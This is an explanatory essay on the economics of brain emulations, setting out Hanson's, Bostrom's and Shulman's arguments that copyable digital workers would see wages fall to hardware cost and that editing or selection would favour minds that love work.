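# Would competition push digital workers to edit themselves into loving work?

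## Copyable workers and why their wages might fall to subsistence

A brain emulation is a software mind that reproduces the working of one particular human brain, and so has that person's memories, skills and habits. Nobody has built one. Economists and philosophers have written about them mostly because, unlike any earlier kind of worker, an emulation could be copied by anyone with the file and a spare computer. Several of these writers expect a market staffed by emulations to push wages down to about the cost of running the hardware. Some also expect it to reward changes to the minds themselves, so that workers come to enjoy work more, need less rest and accept less pay. The second expectation depends on the first, because if wages stayed high, a mind that wanted its evenings free could work less and still cover its running costs.

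### Thirty years of the idea

The wage argument comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years in AI research. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers what would happen if people learned to move a brain into a computer before they learned to write a human-level intelligence from scratch. ("Upload" is the older word for an emulation, which Hanson later called an "em".) The essay already describes a world where copies start life on borrowed money, wages collapse, and values evolve quickly toward those of minds that earn enough to pay for more copies of themselves.

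The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took a darker view in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which competition had left only drab, repetitive work, done by minds that might still be conscious but had lost the games, friendships and jokes that people live for. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) how to improve emulated workers by trial and error on copies. He argued that groups of copies willing to delete themselves for the group's sake would outcompete minds unwilling to do so.

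Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's notes on the first part of that chapter, applies the argument to any cheap, rapidly introduced substitute for human labour, emulated or not. The next notes, *Superintelligence 18*, add that such minds might live much like slaves, and that selection might favour those that like it. Hanson devoted a whole book to the scenario, *The Age of Em* (2016), which he revised and lengthened in 2018.

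Hanson and Bostrom agree on most of the economics but disagree about how good the outcome would be. Hanson writes that being an em seems good to most ems, while Bostrom considers the all-work outcome a long-term existential disaster.

### Porting a brain, then copying it

Hanson compares emulation to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new platform without understanding what the program as a whole does, if she knows the language it is written in. For a brain, the equivalent of knowing the language is a good model of how each small unit, such as a synapse or cell, changes state when other units act on it. Engineers would then take apart a brain, record each unit's state and connections, and simulate them all on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the emulation should respond to the world much as the original person would, even though nobody involved could explain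 how that person thinks.

An emulation of a lawyer could practise law soon after being switched on, but nobody could redesign it. Hanson assumes that complex brains stay poorly understood and that engineers can make only a limited set of small changes to them, which he calls tweaks.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can imitate the diarist's style but will most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for wages because motives are internal causes too. An emulated lawyer would still get bored and want a holiday,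 and an employer could not keep her legal skill and remove the boredom and the wish for a holiday without altering her.

Copying is simple by comparison. Software reads the state of one emulation and writes it to blank hardware, producing two minds that share memories up to that moment and form different ones afterwards. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one scanned human a clan. A copy needs no childhood or schooling because it starts with the original's skills. Some copies would exist only for one task or one working day. Running a mind faster would barely change the cost of a given amount of thinking, because Hanson expects hardware costs to rise roughly in proportion to speed. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would cost about a thousand times as much per hour and do about a thousand times as much thinking.

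### Trying an edit on many copies

An edit is a deliberate change to an emulation's motives, feelings or needs. Nobody in this scenario understands the brain's higher organisation, so people could not design a good edit from first principles, but they could search for one.

Shulman describes a search in which experimenters would make thousands or millions of copies of one capable emulation. They would give the copies different training, or alter the software to mimic a drug, a neurosurgical operation or a genetic change, and then test how well each copy performs. The best performer would become the template for the next generation, and the experimenters would delete the others to free their computers, then repeat the process. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the subject impaired or mentally ill, so he thinks such a programme is feasible only where experimenters can delete failed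 copies.

Hanson also noticed in 1994 that experimenters could rerun a trial from an identical starting point. In a drug trial on ordinary people, the treated and the untreated already differ in many ways, so researchers need large groups to average the differences out. Two copies of one mind would differ at the start only in the edit, so even a small effect on output would show up quickly.

Once a firm finds an edit that works, it can save the edited mind, and every copy made from that file will already have the edit. The firm therefore needs only one success, even if a million other attempts fail. This has no parallel in humans, because a psychiatrist who finds a treatment that works must still treat patients one at a time.

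There are reasons to discount this somewhat. Shulman allows that some improvements would depend on quirks of the mind being tested, and these might spread through one clan but not help another. Hanson, who said he did not advocate such experiments, suspected that investors would not need them. Human values already vary a great deal, so an investor can find people who will work hard for little pay.

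### From one good lawyer to a subsistence wage

Hanson's original example is an uploaded contract lawyer who has no feelings either way about there being more minds like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, her job and the painting on her wall, and the copy would start with none of these. Hanson supposes she would agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living on what it could earn.

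If lawyers' pay is well above what the copy needs to live on, the copy does not need a rich sponsor. An investor can lend it the money for its hardware as a business proposition, and the copy can repay the loan out of its wages and still prefer existing to not existing.

In an invented example, lawyers earn $100 an hour, and the hardware to run a digital one costs $2 an hour. The first copy earns $98 an hour more than it costs to run, and the next earns almost as much. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the fee slightly. Making another copy is still profitable when the fee falls to $50, and even at $10. Copying stops only when pay no longer covers the hardware, or when the lawyer decides that a copy's life at that wage would not be worth living.

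High pay already attracts newcomers to a profession, but they take years to train and the best people are scarce, so pay can stay above cost for a whole career. If workers can be copied, copies of the best lawyer can fill every legal job in the market.

Even if most other lawyers find copying themselves repugnant and refuse to do it, a few willing ones are enough, in Hanson's account, to bring the wage down near the lowest figure that any one of them will accept. The lawyers who refuse lose their jobs, but the total number of contract lawyers rises, and a large share of them are copies of the same woman.

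Hanson later gave Gizmodo a compact version of where pay ends up. In symbols:

w = h + T/n + c

Here w is the wage for a type of job, h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and c is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. If training costs a million dollars and there are a million trained copies, training adds only one dollar to what each copy must earn back, and the wage depends mainly on h and c. The formula includes c because a clan with no rival could charge what it liked, so the wage falls only if a second good candidate appears.

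In the book's passage on wages, which the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced on Econlib, Hanson points out that when copying is easy, the most skilled emulation can be as plentiful as any other. Wages would still have to cover the cost of learning a particular job, but they would mostly stop rewarding general talent. Employers who now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers.

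Shulman makes the same argument in terms of hardware. If renting a computer costs less than a skilled emulation can earn on it, people will keep renting computers to run more emulations, raising rents and lowering wages until the two are equal. Some of what workers lose therefore goes to computer owners, at least until factories have built more computers.

Bostrom's version is about population and barely depends on employers. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. That has held for the past two centuries because people want fewer children than they could support, and because children take about 15 years to grow up. Uploads would have no such delay, and he thinks their numbers could double in days or less, which is faster than any economy can grow. A state that promised every upload a minimum income and put no limit on copying would go bankrupt very quickly.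 By 2014 he had added that the population need not grow to the limit of resources if new minds get their endowment from their parents and not from a common pool, according to the summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 17*. That rule would protect inherited wealth but do much less for wages, since Hanson's lawyer can be copied on credit.

Hanson estimates that by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs as emulations and 1,000 useful tweaks are available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. Nobody has observed a market of this kind, so these figures are best taken as orders of magnitude. A mind at the upper end of that range could still take many unpaid hours. Because the estimate assumes the tweaks are available, it describes wages in a world where people have already been editing workers for some time.

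Subsistence wages would leave Hanson's ems poor mainly in time, because every hour they run costs money and their pay covers few hours in which they earn nothing. They need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or grime, and they spend their leisure in very comfortable virtual surroundings. Hanson expects the fraction of world income that goes to wages to rise, although each worker's pay is small.

### What would keep wages up

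The argument depends on cheap scanning and cheap hardware, minds willing to copy themselves, competition between them, and no effective limit on the number of copies. It also depends on emulations taking over human jobs instead of making human workers more productive. *Superintelligence 17* contrasts Bostrom's view with that of the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks smart machines will always complement people and will only change which people they complement. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson replies that this is plausible for machines very unlike us, which leave many tasks that humans do better. He argues that emulations are so like us that if they are much better at any job, they are probably better at nearly all of them. He seems to be right about emulations, since a copy of a contract lawyer is about as close a substitute for a contract lawyer as possible.

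Hardware matters most because its price sets the wage floor. If running an emulation costs more than hiring a human, no employer will use one, and human wages will stay where they are. At present the floor would be far above human wages. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one human emulation running at normal speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the graphics processors that AI companies use. At an illustrative price of one dollar per processor-hour, an hour of the lawyer's time would cost $10,000 to $40,000. The post projects about 40 million such processors worldwide at the end of 2026, enough to run some 2,000 emulations.

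Expensive scanning offers wages only limited protection. Hanson argued that even if uploading cost a lot, or few people volunteered, uploads would still displace other workers, only more slowly. A handful of early scans might then supply billions of copies and fill almost every job. But a few clans could collude on wages more easily than a thousand could, so wages might stop falling well above the hardware cost.

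If scans are plentiful but nobody capable will work for a pittance, wages fall to the lowest pay that a competent mind will accept and stay there. Hanson calls this a values limit. He concedes that it would bind if values stayed as they are, because few people who would make productive uploads today would work at subsistence pay. But he argues that values will change, since the minds willing to work for the least will be the ones that multiply. The wage argument therefore relies on the claim about changing motives, which in turn relies on the wage argument. The reasoning is not quite circular, because the early fall in wages, from $100 to $10 in the lawyer's case, requires only a few ordinary people with modest demands. The final fall to the hardware cost requires minds with unusual or edited values.

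Competition could fail to push wages down even with many willing minds. In a footnote, Hanson says there must be enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high, and he expects some copy families to decide centrally how many members to have. Shulman explains why they would want to. A lineage that found a valuable improvement and then copied itself without restraint would drive wages to subsistence and capture little of the improvement's value. If it limited its numbers instead, it could keep the price of its labour up and collect the profit, though individual copies might see none of the money if the lineage spent it on further experiments. The advantage would last until a rival lineage offering equally good workers undercut it.

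Governments could also cap or tax copying, or set a minimum wage. Hanson agreed with Gizmodo's suggestion that a minimum wage could force pay up. An effective worldwide limit on copying would defeat the argument, because pay could stay above the cost of running a worker if nobody were allowed to make more copies. Hanson grants this in *The Age of Em* but doubts that anyone could manage the surveillance needed to enforce such a limit.

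### Brain emulation and AI in 2026

Brain emulation is still at the fruit fly stage. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring maps of adult fly brains, but for humans only a map of about one cubic millimetre of cortex, from a brain of more than a million. No one has yet recorded the activity of over 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain simultaneously at single-cell resolution. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons walking and grooming in a simulated body, but according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) the model cannot form memories. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system that September. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates that full fly and zebrafish emulations will take three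 to eight years and a human one probably a few decades.

AI other than emulations has advanced much faster than Hanson expected. He assumed that it would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which would leave a substantial era of high demand for emulated labour. He based this on an informal survey. In a talk on the book, he said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in their field how far it had come in that time, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human level, with no acceleration. At that pace, the rest would take two to four centuries.

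AI progress has made that assumption outdated. AI systems not based on brain scans already do a great deal of skilled work, while a human emulation is still decades away. The LessWrong post predicts artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do roughly any intellectual job a person can, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It gives a human emulation little chance of arriving first.

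If some other kind of AI does a lawyer's work for less than it costs to run an emulated lawyer, emulations earn nothing at that job, and no labour market selects among them. *The Age of Em* has lost its main premise as a forecast of the coming economy. Its reasoning from copying to wages would still apply to any mind that others can copy cheaply, that competes for paid work, and that has motives like ours. The motives matter as much as the copying, because an employer has nothing to edit out of a worker that never wanted rest or company.

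## What a work-loving edit would change

A work-loving edit is a deliberate change that makes a mind like work more, want to work more, need less sleep and rest, want other things less, or accept lower pay. Any one of these changes could happen without the others, though writers on emulations often treat them as one. For example, a lawyer could enjoy drafting contracts more and still stop work at 5 p.m., or she could work until midnight without enjoying it.

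### Five changes to one lawyer

Suppose the emulated contract lawyer, whose hardware costs $2 an hour, starts out with ordinary human habits.

If an edit makes a digital worker like her work more, her working hours improve by definition. The employer's gain is less certain, though she may accept lower pay for a job she enjoys and be slower to quit. Whether contented workers also produce more is a separate question.

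An edit that makes her want to work more directly gives the employer longer hours and more effort. She starts early, asks for the next file and gets restless on Sundays. She can do all this without enjoying drafting any more than before, and the restlessness may be unpleasant.

Sleep costs money because the hardware runs all night. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day, meaning a day as the emulation experiences it. The lawyer's 12 hours of wages must then cover 24 hours of hardware, so her break-even wage is $4 an hour. With an eight-hour workday it is $6. If an edit let her work 18 hours a day equally well, her break-even wage would fall to about $2.70, and her work might feel the same as before. The edit would have to remove her need for rest, though, because if she only stopped noticing her tiredness, she would make more mistakes.

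A digital worker also uses hardware when she spends an evening with her partner or works on a painting. An edit that weakened her interest in these things would free that time and some of her attention during the day. She would miss her evenings less, which might be a relief if she could not afford them anyway, but she would lose the pleasure they gave her and would not enjoy her work any more than before.

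An edit could also lower the pay she will accept and change nothing else. She would find contracts as dull as ever but draft them for a wage she once refused. This matters most early on, when few capable people would work for close to the hardware cost. Later, wages would have little room to fall. When a reviewer asked whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, Hanson guessed that 10% would be typical. Eliminating that margin would save an employer about 9% of the wage, while the 18-hour day would lower the break-even wage by a third.

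### Wanting without liking

Researchers can change how hard an animal will work for something without changing how much it enjoys it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Kent Berridge (2018) uses "wanting" for an urge, dependent on the brain's dopamine systems, towards a reward, and "liking" for the pleasure the reward gives. Both differ from desire in the everyday sense of a considered goal. A smoker who has decided to quit may still feel a strong urge for a cigarette that she does not expect to enjoy.

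Rats cannot report pleasure, but they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. They never chose to eat or drink, and pursued no other reward. But when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats still showed the normal signs of pleasure.

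Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but their facial reactions showed no increase in pleasure. The review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* adds that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food.

Robinson and Berridge also describe a study in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. One delivered saline, and the other a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or measurable effect on the heart and circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

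An employer who pays for output could therefore choose an edit that made the lawyer want to work without making her like it. She would keep starting the next contract and might be unable to explain why. An edit that raised only her liking would be less useful to the employer. If she resembled the dopamine-depleted rats, she would enjoy any contract someone gave her but never start one herself.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), holds that how much we want something normally depends on how rewarding it is. He thinks the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. This is a reason to expect that most ordinary workaholics find some reward in their work, but not that edited ones would, because an edit is artificial interference.

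A more serious gap is that these experiments used food and drugs, so they do not show that anyone could attach such an urge to contract law. Robinson and Berridge think that in addiction the urge narrows onto a drug because the drug and its cues repeatedly coincide with dopamine activity. An experimenter might try pairing unfinished contracts with dopamine activity in the same way. The urge also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over, so an employer might be able to confine the lawyer's urge to the office.

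In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander worries about bosses who control a switch for their workers' reward centres. He concedes that using it freely would at least produce a lot of pleasure. If Robinson and Berridge are right, a switch that acted on dopamine would produce urges but no extra pleasure.

### How far Hanson thinks edits could go

Hanson told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that the small changes he calls tweaks would have only limited consequences. He allows for moderate enhancements, at most a doubling of IQ, before returns diminish.

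He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely, because the brain is so complex. He considers it more likely that they would become less inclined toward activities such as art, sex and parenting. An edited lawyer could still paint but would seldom feel like it. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, including those that support social life and those that humans share with most other mammals.

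Hanson's most detailed example is sex. Emulations do not need it to reproduce, and it takes time and attention, so they might try tweaks that act like castration. The effect could be temporary, and perhaps emulations could consciously switch it on and off. Hanson still thinks demand for sex and romance would probably persist, since eunuchs have often wanted to marry and many had active sex lives.

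Alexander finds this much too cautious. He points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already suppresses sexual desire, and he expects emulations to adopt such a tweak almost immediately. The drug is good evidence that the edit is feasible but weaker evidence that anyone would profit from it, since that depends on how much working time sexual desire takes up.

Hanson's limits rule out few work-loving edits, because most only need to change inclinations. A lawyer who rarely feels like painting is as useful to her employer as one who cannot paint. Sleep may be the exception. Mammals in general sleep, and Alexander assumes that the need is built into the brain and would remain in an accurate emulation. Removing that need would save more hardware time than any other edit, but if he is right, it may also be among the hardest edits to make.

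### Similar workers without an edit

An employer can avoid paying for sleep without changing the brain. The lawyer sleeps for one night, and in the morning the firm saves her state. Each day it starts a new copy from that file, and the copy wakes rested and works until evening. The firm then ends the copy or retires it to hardware that runs very slowly and cheaply. Hanson calls these short-lived copies spurs. He expects them to do most of the work, and he told MIT IDE that most emulations would last only a few hours.

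Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three. Savings of that size could come from paying for the lawyer's hardware only while she works. If she lives continuously and works 12 hours a day, her hardware costs $48 a day. A copy that exists only for those 12 hours costs $24. For an eight-hour day, the figures are $48 and $16.

Copying can also remove the need for breaks. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson reports that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest. A worker therefore needs about six minutes of rest after an hour's work, or roughly a tenth of the day. A copy that lasts only an hour can skip this rest, which is one reason Hanson expects many tasks to take about an hour.

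In *Ems Freshly Trained?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines thousands of copies training for a job for ten subjective years. The best one takes a long holiday, and the firm then makes millions of copies of it, which all remember the holiday and each do one month of hard labour. If 2,000 copies train and two million work, the training adds up to 240,000 months of experience and the labour to two million. Most of the total experience is therefore hard labour, even though it makes up less than 1% of the life each worker remembers.

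Alexander also mentions the option of speeding a worker up a thousandfold for a week's holiday, so that she is back in about ten minutes. That solves the employer's scheduling problem but saves little or no money, because her week costs about as much to run at either speed.

When a short-lived copy ends, whatever it learned is lost. So Alexander's example of a suitable worker is a surgeon whose operations do not depend on what happened the day before. A lawyer in a six-week negotiation, by contrast, would have to brief her replacement every morning. The arrangement also needs people who can accept it. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of such a copy as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Alexander thinks at least some people will feel this way, and that they will be the ones who volunteer.

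Employers could also look for people who already love work. In *Are Workaholics Human?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that the first generation of emulations would come from humans who are very productive and willing to work very hard. They would rest little longer than they needed to recover. Bryan Caplan, on Econlib, expects employers to choose docile people as well. Employers could make a few dozen copies of a candidate, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and hold every later copy to the standard these test copies reached.

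The first people scanned would need more than the right temperament. Hanson told Fitch that the first scans would probably destroy the original brain, so these people must accept that. They must also be known to the companies doing the scanning and have skills that many customers will pay for. Few people may meet all these conditions and also love work. The pool should grow as scanning spreads, but every human in it will still need sleep.

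Together, the two methods could achieve most of what an employer would want from a work-loving edit. A contented workaholic already likes work, wants to do it and may accept low wages, and copying her each morning spares the employer the cost of her nights and weekends. Edits would still be useful in jobs that need months of continuous memory, or where employers want a trait that no suitable human has. But a market could fill with tireless, willing workers before anyone found a good edit.

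### Borderline cases

Suppose the lawyer has a focus setting that she turns on for an hour to finish a difficult clause. If it only sharpens her attention, it improves an ability without changing her motives, as a cup of coffee might. If it also stops her wanting anything else, it is a work-loving edit while it is on. Alexander imagines the stronger version, a simulated stimulant whose dose goes up whenever a worker starts to think about philosophy.

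In *How Human Are Meditators?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes that such an edit target the default mode network, a set of brain regions active when the mind wanders. He notes that experienced meditators work hard to quieten it. He also quotes the writer Sam Harris on research in which people reported being lost in thought 46.9% of the time and were less happy at those times. The lawyer might therefore enjoy her hour of focus. But a lawyer also needs to guess what other people think and to reason about morality, and the same network is involved in both.

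If she can turn the setting off, she can also judge the hour afterwards, with her ordinary wants restored. A short-lived copy may never have that chance. If the firm starts it with the setting on and ends it that evening, the setting stays on for its whole separate life.

A deliberate edit that permanently removes her interest in friends is also a work-loving edit, because it makes her want other things less, even if she likes contracts no better than before. It might do the employer more harm than good, since Hanson expects the most productive emulations to tend to be extraverted and married, and he thinks the brain's social features are among the hardest to remove. If her interest in friends faded after years of long hours, that would not be an edit. Hanson once asked readers of Overcoming Bias which parts of life shrink most for people who work 80 hours a week, because he had found little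 academic research on it.

A contented workaholic whom nobody has edited may have the same wants as a lawyer who has had several edits, and work the same hours for the same pay. She still doesn't count as a case of work-loving editing, because the term refers to how a mind came to be as it is. An employer would have no reason to care about the difference. Anyone who objects to the edited lawyer's life because it contains so little besides work has the same objection to the workaholic's. A critic who thinks the workaholic's life is fine but still objects to the lawyer's must object to the editing itself, or to what the lawyer lost by it.

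## The argument that selection favours minds that love work

Employers who search for contented workaholics and copy the ones they find change what the average worker is like without changing any individual worker. This is selection: some types of mind become more common because people copy them more, whether or not anyone intends that result. The argument that selection would favour minds that love work has five premises:

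1. Minds differ in how much they love work.
2. A copy loves work as much as its original did.
3. Loving work raises what a mind earns, after it has paid for the hardware it runs on.
4. Those earnings pay for more copies.
5. Nothing else about such minds cancels the advantage.

If all five stay true for long enough, almost every mind will love work. Most of the argument is in Hanson's original essay in the magazine Extropy (1994). He expected that the few early uploads who were willing to work for the least, and who valued life even when it was hard, would soon set the dominant values.

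### What an hour of rest costs

If hardware costs 1 unit an hour, a worker who sleeps for 8 hours a day, rests for 4 and works for 12 must earn 24/12, or 2.00 units, per working hour to break even. If an edit lets her sleep for 4 hours, rest for 2 and work for 18, she needs only 24/18, or 1.33. The break-even wage for a short-lived copy that only works approaches 1, though somebody still has to pay for the rested original it came from.

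Now let the market wage be 2.00. The 12-hour worker earns 24 units a day and spends 24. The 18-hour worker earns 36, spends 24 and has 12 left, which would cover half the cost of running another copy. Call the time it takes to spend this surplus on new copies a copying round. If both types spend all they have left on copies, every two 18-hour workers become three by the end of a round, while the number of 12-hour workers stays the same.

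As the 18-hour workers multiply, the wage falls. At 1.33 units an hour they break even, and their numbers stop growing. A 12-hour worker at that wage earns 16 units a day and owes 24, so the number of 12-hour workers shrinks by a third each round. At any wage, the ratio of 18-hour to 12-hour workers rises by 50% each round, because the 18-hour workers work 50% more hours.

Shulman likewise argues that at subsistence wages, even a modest productivity advantage would let a new lineage outbid the others for computers, and minds that depend on their wages could no longer afford to run.

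### From one in a million to half the population

If a type makes up a share p of the population, its odds are p/(1 − p). When it grows faster than everyone else by a fraction s per round, those odds rise by a factor of 1 + s each time. A type that starts at one in a million makes up half the population when its odds reach 1, which takes n rounds:

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1 + s)

At 5% faster growth, n is about 283, and at 50% it is about 34. The table gives the figures for several daily schedules, each compared with the ordinary worker in the first row.

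| Hours of sleep, rest and work | Break-even wage | Growth advantage per round | Rounds from one in a million to half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 4, 12 | 2.00 | none | never |
| 8, 3.4, 12.6 | 1.90 | 5% | 283 |
| 8, 2, 14 | 1.71 | 17% | 90 |
| 8, 0, 16 | 1.50 | 33% | 48 |
| 4, 2, 18 | 1.33 | 50% | 34 |

An extra 36 minutes of work a day is enough for the 5% advantage. The extra work cuts into sleep only in the last row. A worker who still sleeps for eight hours can't break even below 1.50, however much she loves her job.

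The growing type would be easy to overlook for most of this time. With a 5% advantage, it is still only one in a thousand of the population after 141 rounds, and reaching half takes about 141 more.

If each round took a human generation of 25 years, 283 rounds would take about 7,000 years. Hanson thought in 1994 that selection was too slow to adapt human values to a fast-changing world, and that copying would let it catch up. He expects an emulation economy to double every few weeks. If each round took one week, 283 rounds would take about five and a half years, and 34 would take eight months.

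All of this assumes that the advantage stays the same from round to round and that copies keep the trait.

### Variation and inheritance

Minds clearly differ in how much they love work. Bostrom thinks some people alive today would surely upload, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure if that increased their fitness. He therefore thinks preventing new types of this kind would be useless, because the existing ones would multiply anyway. They would have to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make that happen.

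Groups with unusual values can grow quickly even though human parents pass on their values unreliably. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average. The sect has kept growing although many members leave. If seven of a couple's nine children left, the remaining two would still replace their parents.

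The premise that a love of work is inherited seems safer for emulations than it has ever been for people, because a copy starts with all its original's values. The copy may still get bored later. Bostrom notes that error checking could almost eliminate accidental changes in copying, but that learning, growth and enhancement could still alter a character in unpredicted ways. While a work-loving type is rare, it can keep spreading despite some of these losses. With a 5% advantage, it spreads unless more than about 4.8% of its members lose the trait each round. With a 50% advantage, it can lose up to a third. A firm can also replace a bored copy with a fresh one from the saved file.

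### Whether loving work pays

The claim that love of work raises earnings is much weaker. The 18-hour worker gains because she needs less sleep and rest, whether or not she likes her work.

Liking a job can affect how long people work. *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work* (Epstein and Kimball, 2021) offers a theory of why hours can stay roughly constant while wages rise. Higher pay lets people afford more leisure, but if jobs also become more pleasant, they may keep working as long as before. The theory concerns people who can afford to cut back. An emulation on a subsistence wage can't, so even one that hates contracts will work its 12 hours, because otherwise it stops running.

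Love of work should therefore matter most while wages are well above the break-even level. A lawyer who can cover her costs with six hours' pay may spend the rest of the day painting. Another lawyer, who would rather draft contracts, works twelve hours and has money left to pay for a copy of herself. Once wages fall to subsistence, loving work helps only if it makes the worker get more done in the same running hours or need less rest.

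Selection also favours other motives, because a worker driven by ambition, duty or fear of being switched off earns as much as one who enjoys the job, if she works as long and as well. The argument therefore supports a prediction of long hours at low pay better than a prediction that workers will love their work, which needs further support.

Longer hours could also mean worse work. The 18-hour worker loses her whole advantage if her output per hour falls by a third, since 18 hours at two-thirds output are worth 12 ordinary ones. If it falls by a fifth, her advantage shrinks from 50% to 20%, and her type takes about 76 rounds instead of 34 to reach half the population.

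Hanson himself doubts that removing traits unrelated to work would make workers much more productive. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he responds to Scott Alexander, who had imagined emulations without sexual desire or wandering thoughts. Hanson points out that Alexander has a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays. He doubts that drugs to remove such distractions would make Alexander substantially more productive, and thinks many copies of Alexander, much as he is, would be in demand in an emulation economy.

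### Whether earnings turn into copies

A mind that works 18 hours a day but gives the surplus to an art museum does not multiply. Hanson predicted in 1994 that uploads who were too reluctant to copy themselves would have a shrinking share of wealth and population. Uploads who copied themselves wildly because they liked the company would become numerous for a while, but would then lose out too. In the long run, he expected selection to favour whatever brings a lineage the highest return on its investments, including investments in skills and leisure.

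The worker doesn't have to want copies of herself, as long as she lets investors pay for them. Hanson expected lenders with foresight to look for capable people with the most extreme and easily changed values, since these people would be the most likely to repay. Selection could then work faster than ordinary evolution, because lenders would pick the winners in advance.

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990), which Hanson cites, models the general idea mathematically. In the model, people with different preferences reproduce in a world of limited resources. In the long run everyone has the preferences that give the greatest biological fitness, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People then act as if they valued the well-being of later generations as much as their own. The blog post *Natural selection and saving* explains that in the model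 harsh environments favour a stronger taste for work and saving. How hard people work depends on their environment, so the model does not imply that selection always favours the longest possible hours. An emulation on a subsistence wage lives in about as harsh an environment as any, though the model was built for people who have children.

### What could cancel the advantage

Hanson expected selection to eliminate only "frills", meaning consumption that does not contribute its share to long-term productivity. An evening off that improves the next day's drafting is not a frill, and a worker who gave it up would be at a disadvantage.

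He raised a different kind of drawback in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman's argument about self-sacrificing groups of copies. He wrote that human minds have already evolved for loyal teamwork over a long time, so pushing them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Diligence may be similar. If humans are already about as industrious as they can be without getting worse at other things, a mind edited to be more industrious would lose some other ability.

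In the same post, Hanson argues that a single mind kept as the source of all copies would be a poor fit for many jobs. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than a copy that has adapted to it, and merging what different copies have learned may be hard. This would preserve some variety among workers, but mostly in skill, and the specialists could still all be workaholics.

Play might also survive because it signals qualities that are hard to see. A peacock's tail shows peahens that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and human wit or dancing may work in a similar way. Bostrom is sceptical. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need in order to reproduce. Uploads might also have easier ways to prove their worth. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly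 would have little need to judge it by its wit. Some wasteful displays also have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

### Converted or displaced

In *Ems Like Alters?*, Hanson recalls that hunters found farming repugnant at first, and that farmers later felt the same about industry. The few groups that adopted the new way of life did so well that the others "were eventually converted or displaced".

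A population of emulations could come to love work through editing or through selection. An ordinary lawyer might have herself edited to love work so that she can keep her job. If every lawyer does the same, the whole profession changes without any new copies being made. Under selection, customers hire copies of the keenest lawyer and the rest find no work, so the average lawyer becomes much keener even though no individual lawyer's motives have changed.

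A ban on editing would not stop the copying of natural workaholics, and a ban on copying would leave workers under pressure to edit themselves wherever they compete for jobs. If most people refused to alter themselves, conversion would slow, but displacement might speed up because more of the market would be left to the few who agreed.

Farming offers evidence that displacement can happen. The economist Jacob Weisdorf's *Made for Toil* (2007) reports that early farming populations grew up to 60 times as fast as foraging ones. He argues that farming gave an advantage to people whose metabolism suited long hours of labour. In his account, bodies changed over many generations, and nobody had to decide to become more industrious. His explanation of why people took up such laborious work is less well established than the fact that farmers multiplied.

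In *Will humanity choose its future?* (2025), Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He counts the rise of agriculture as a past case. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that farming produced more calories from the same land, so farming communities grew faster and could outfight foragers, although life was in various ways much worse for farmers.

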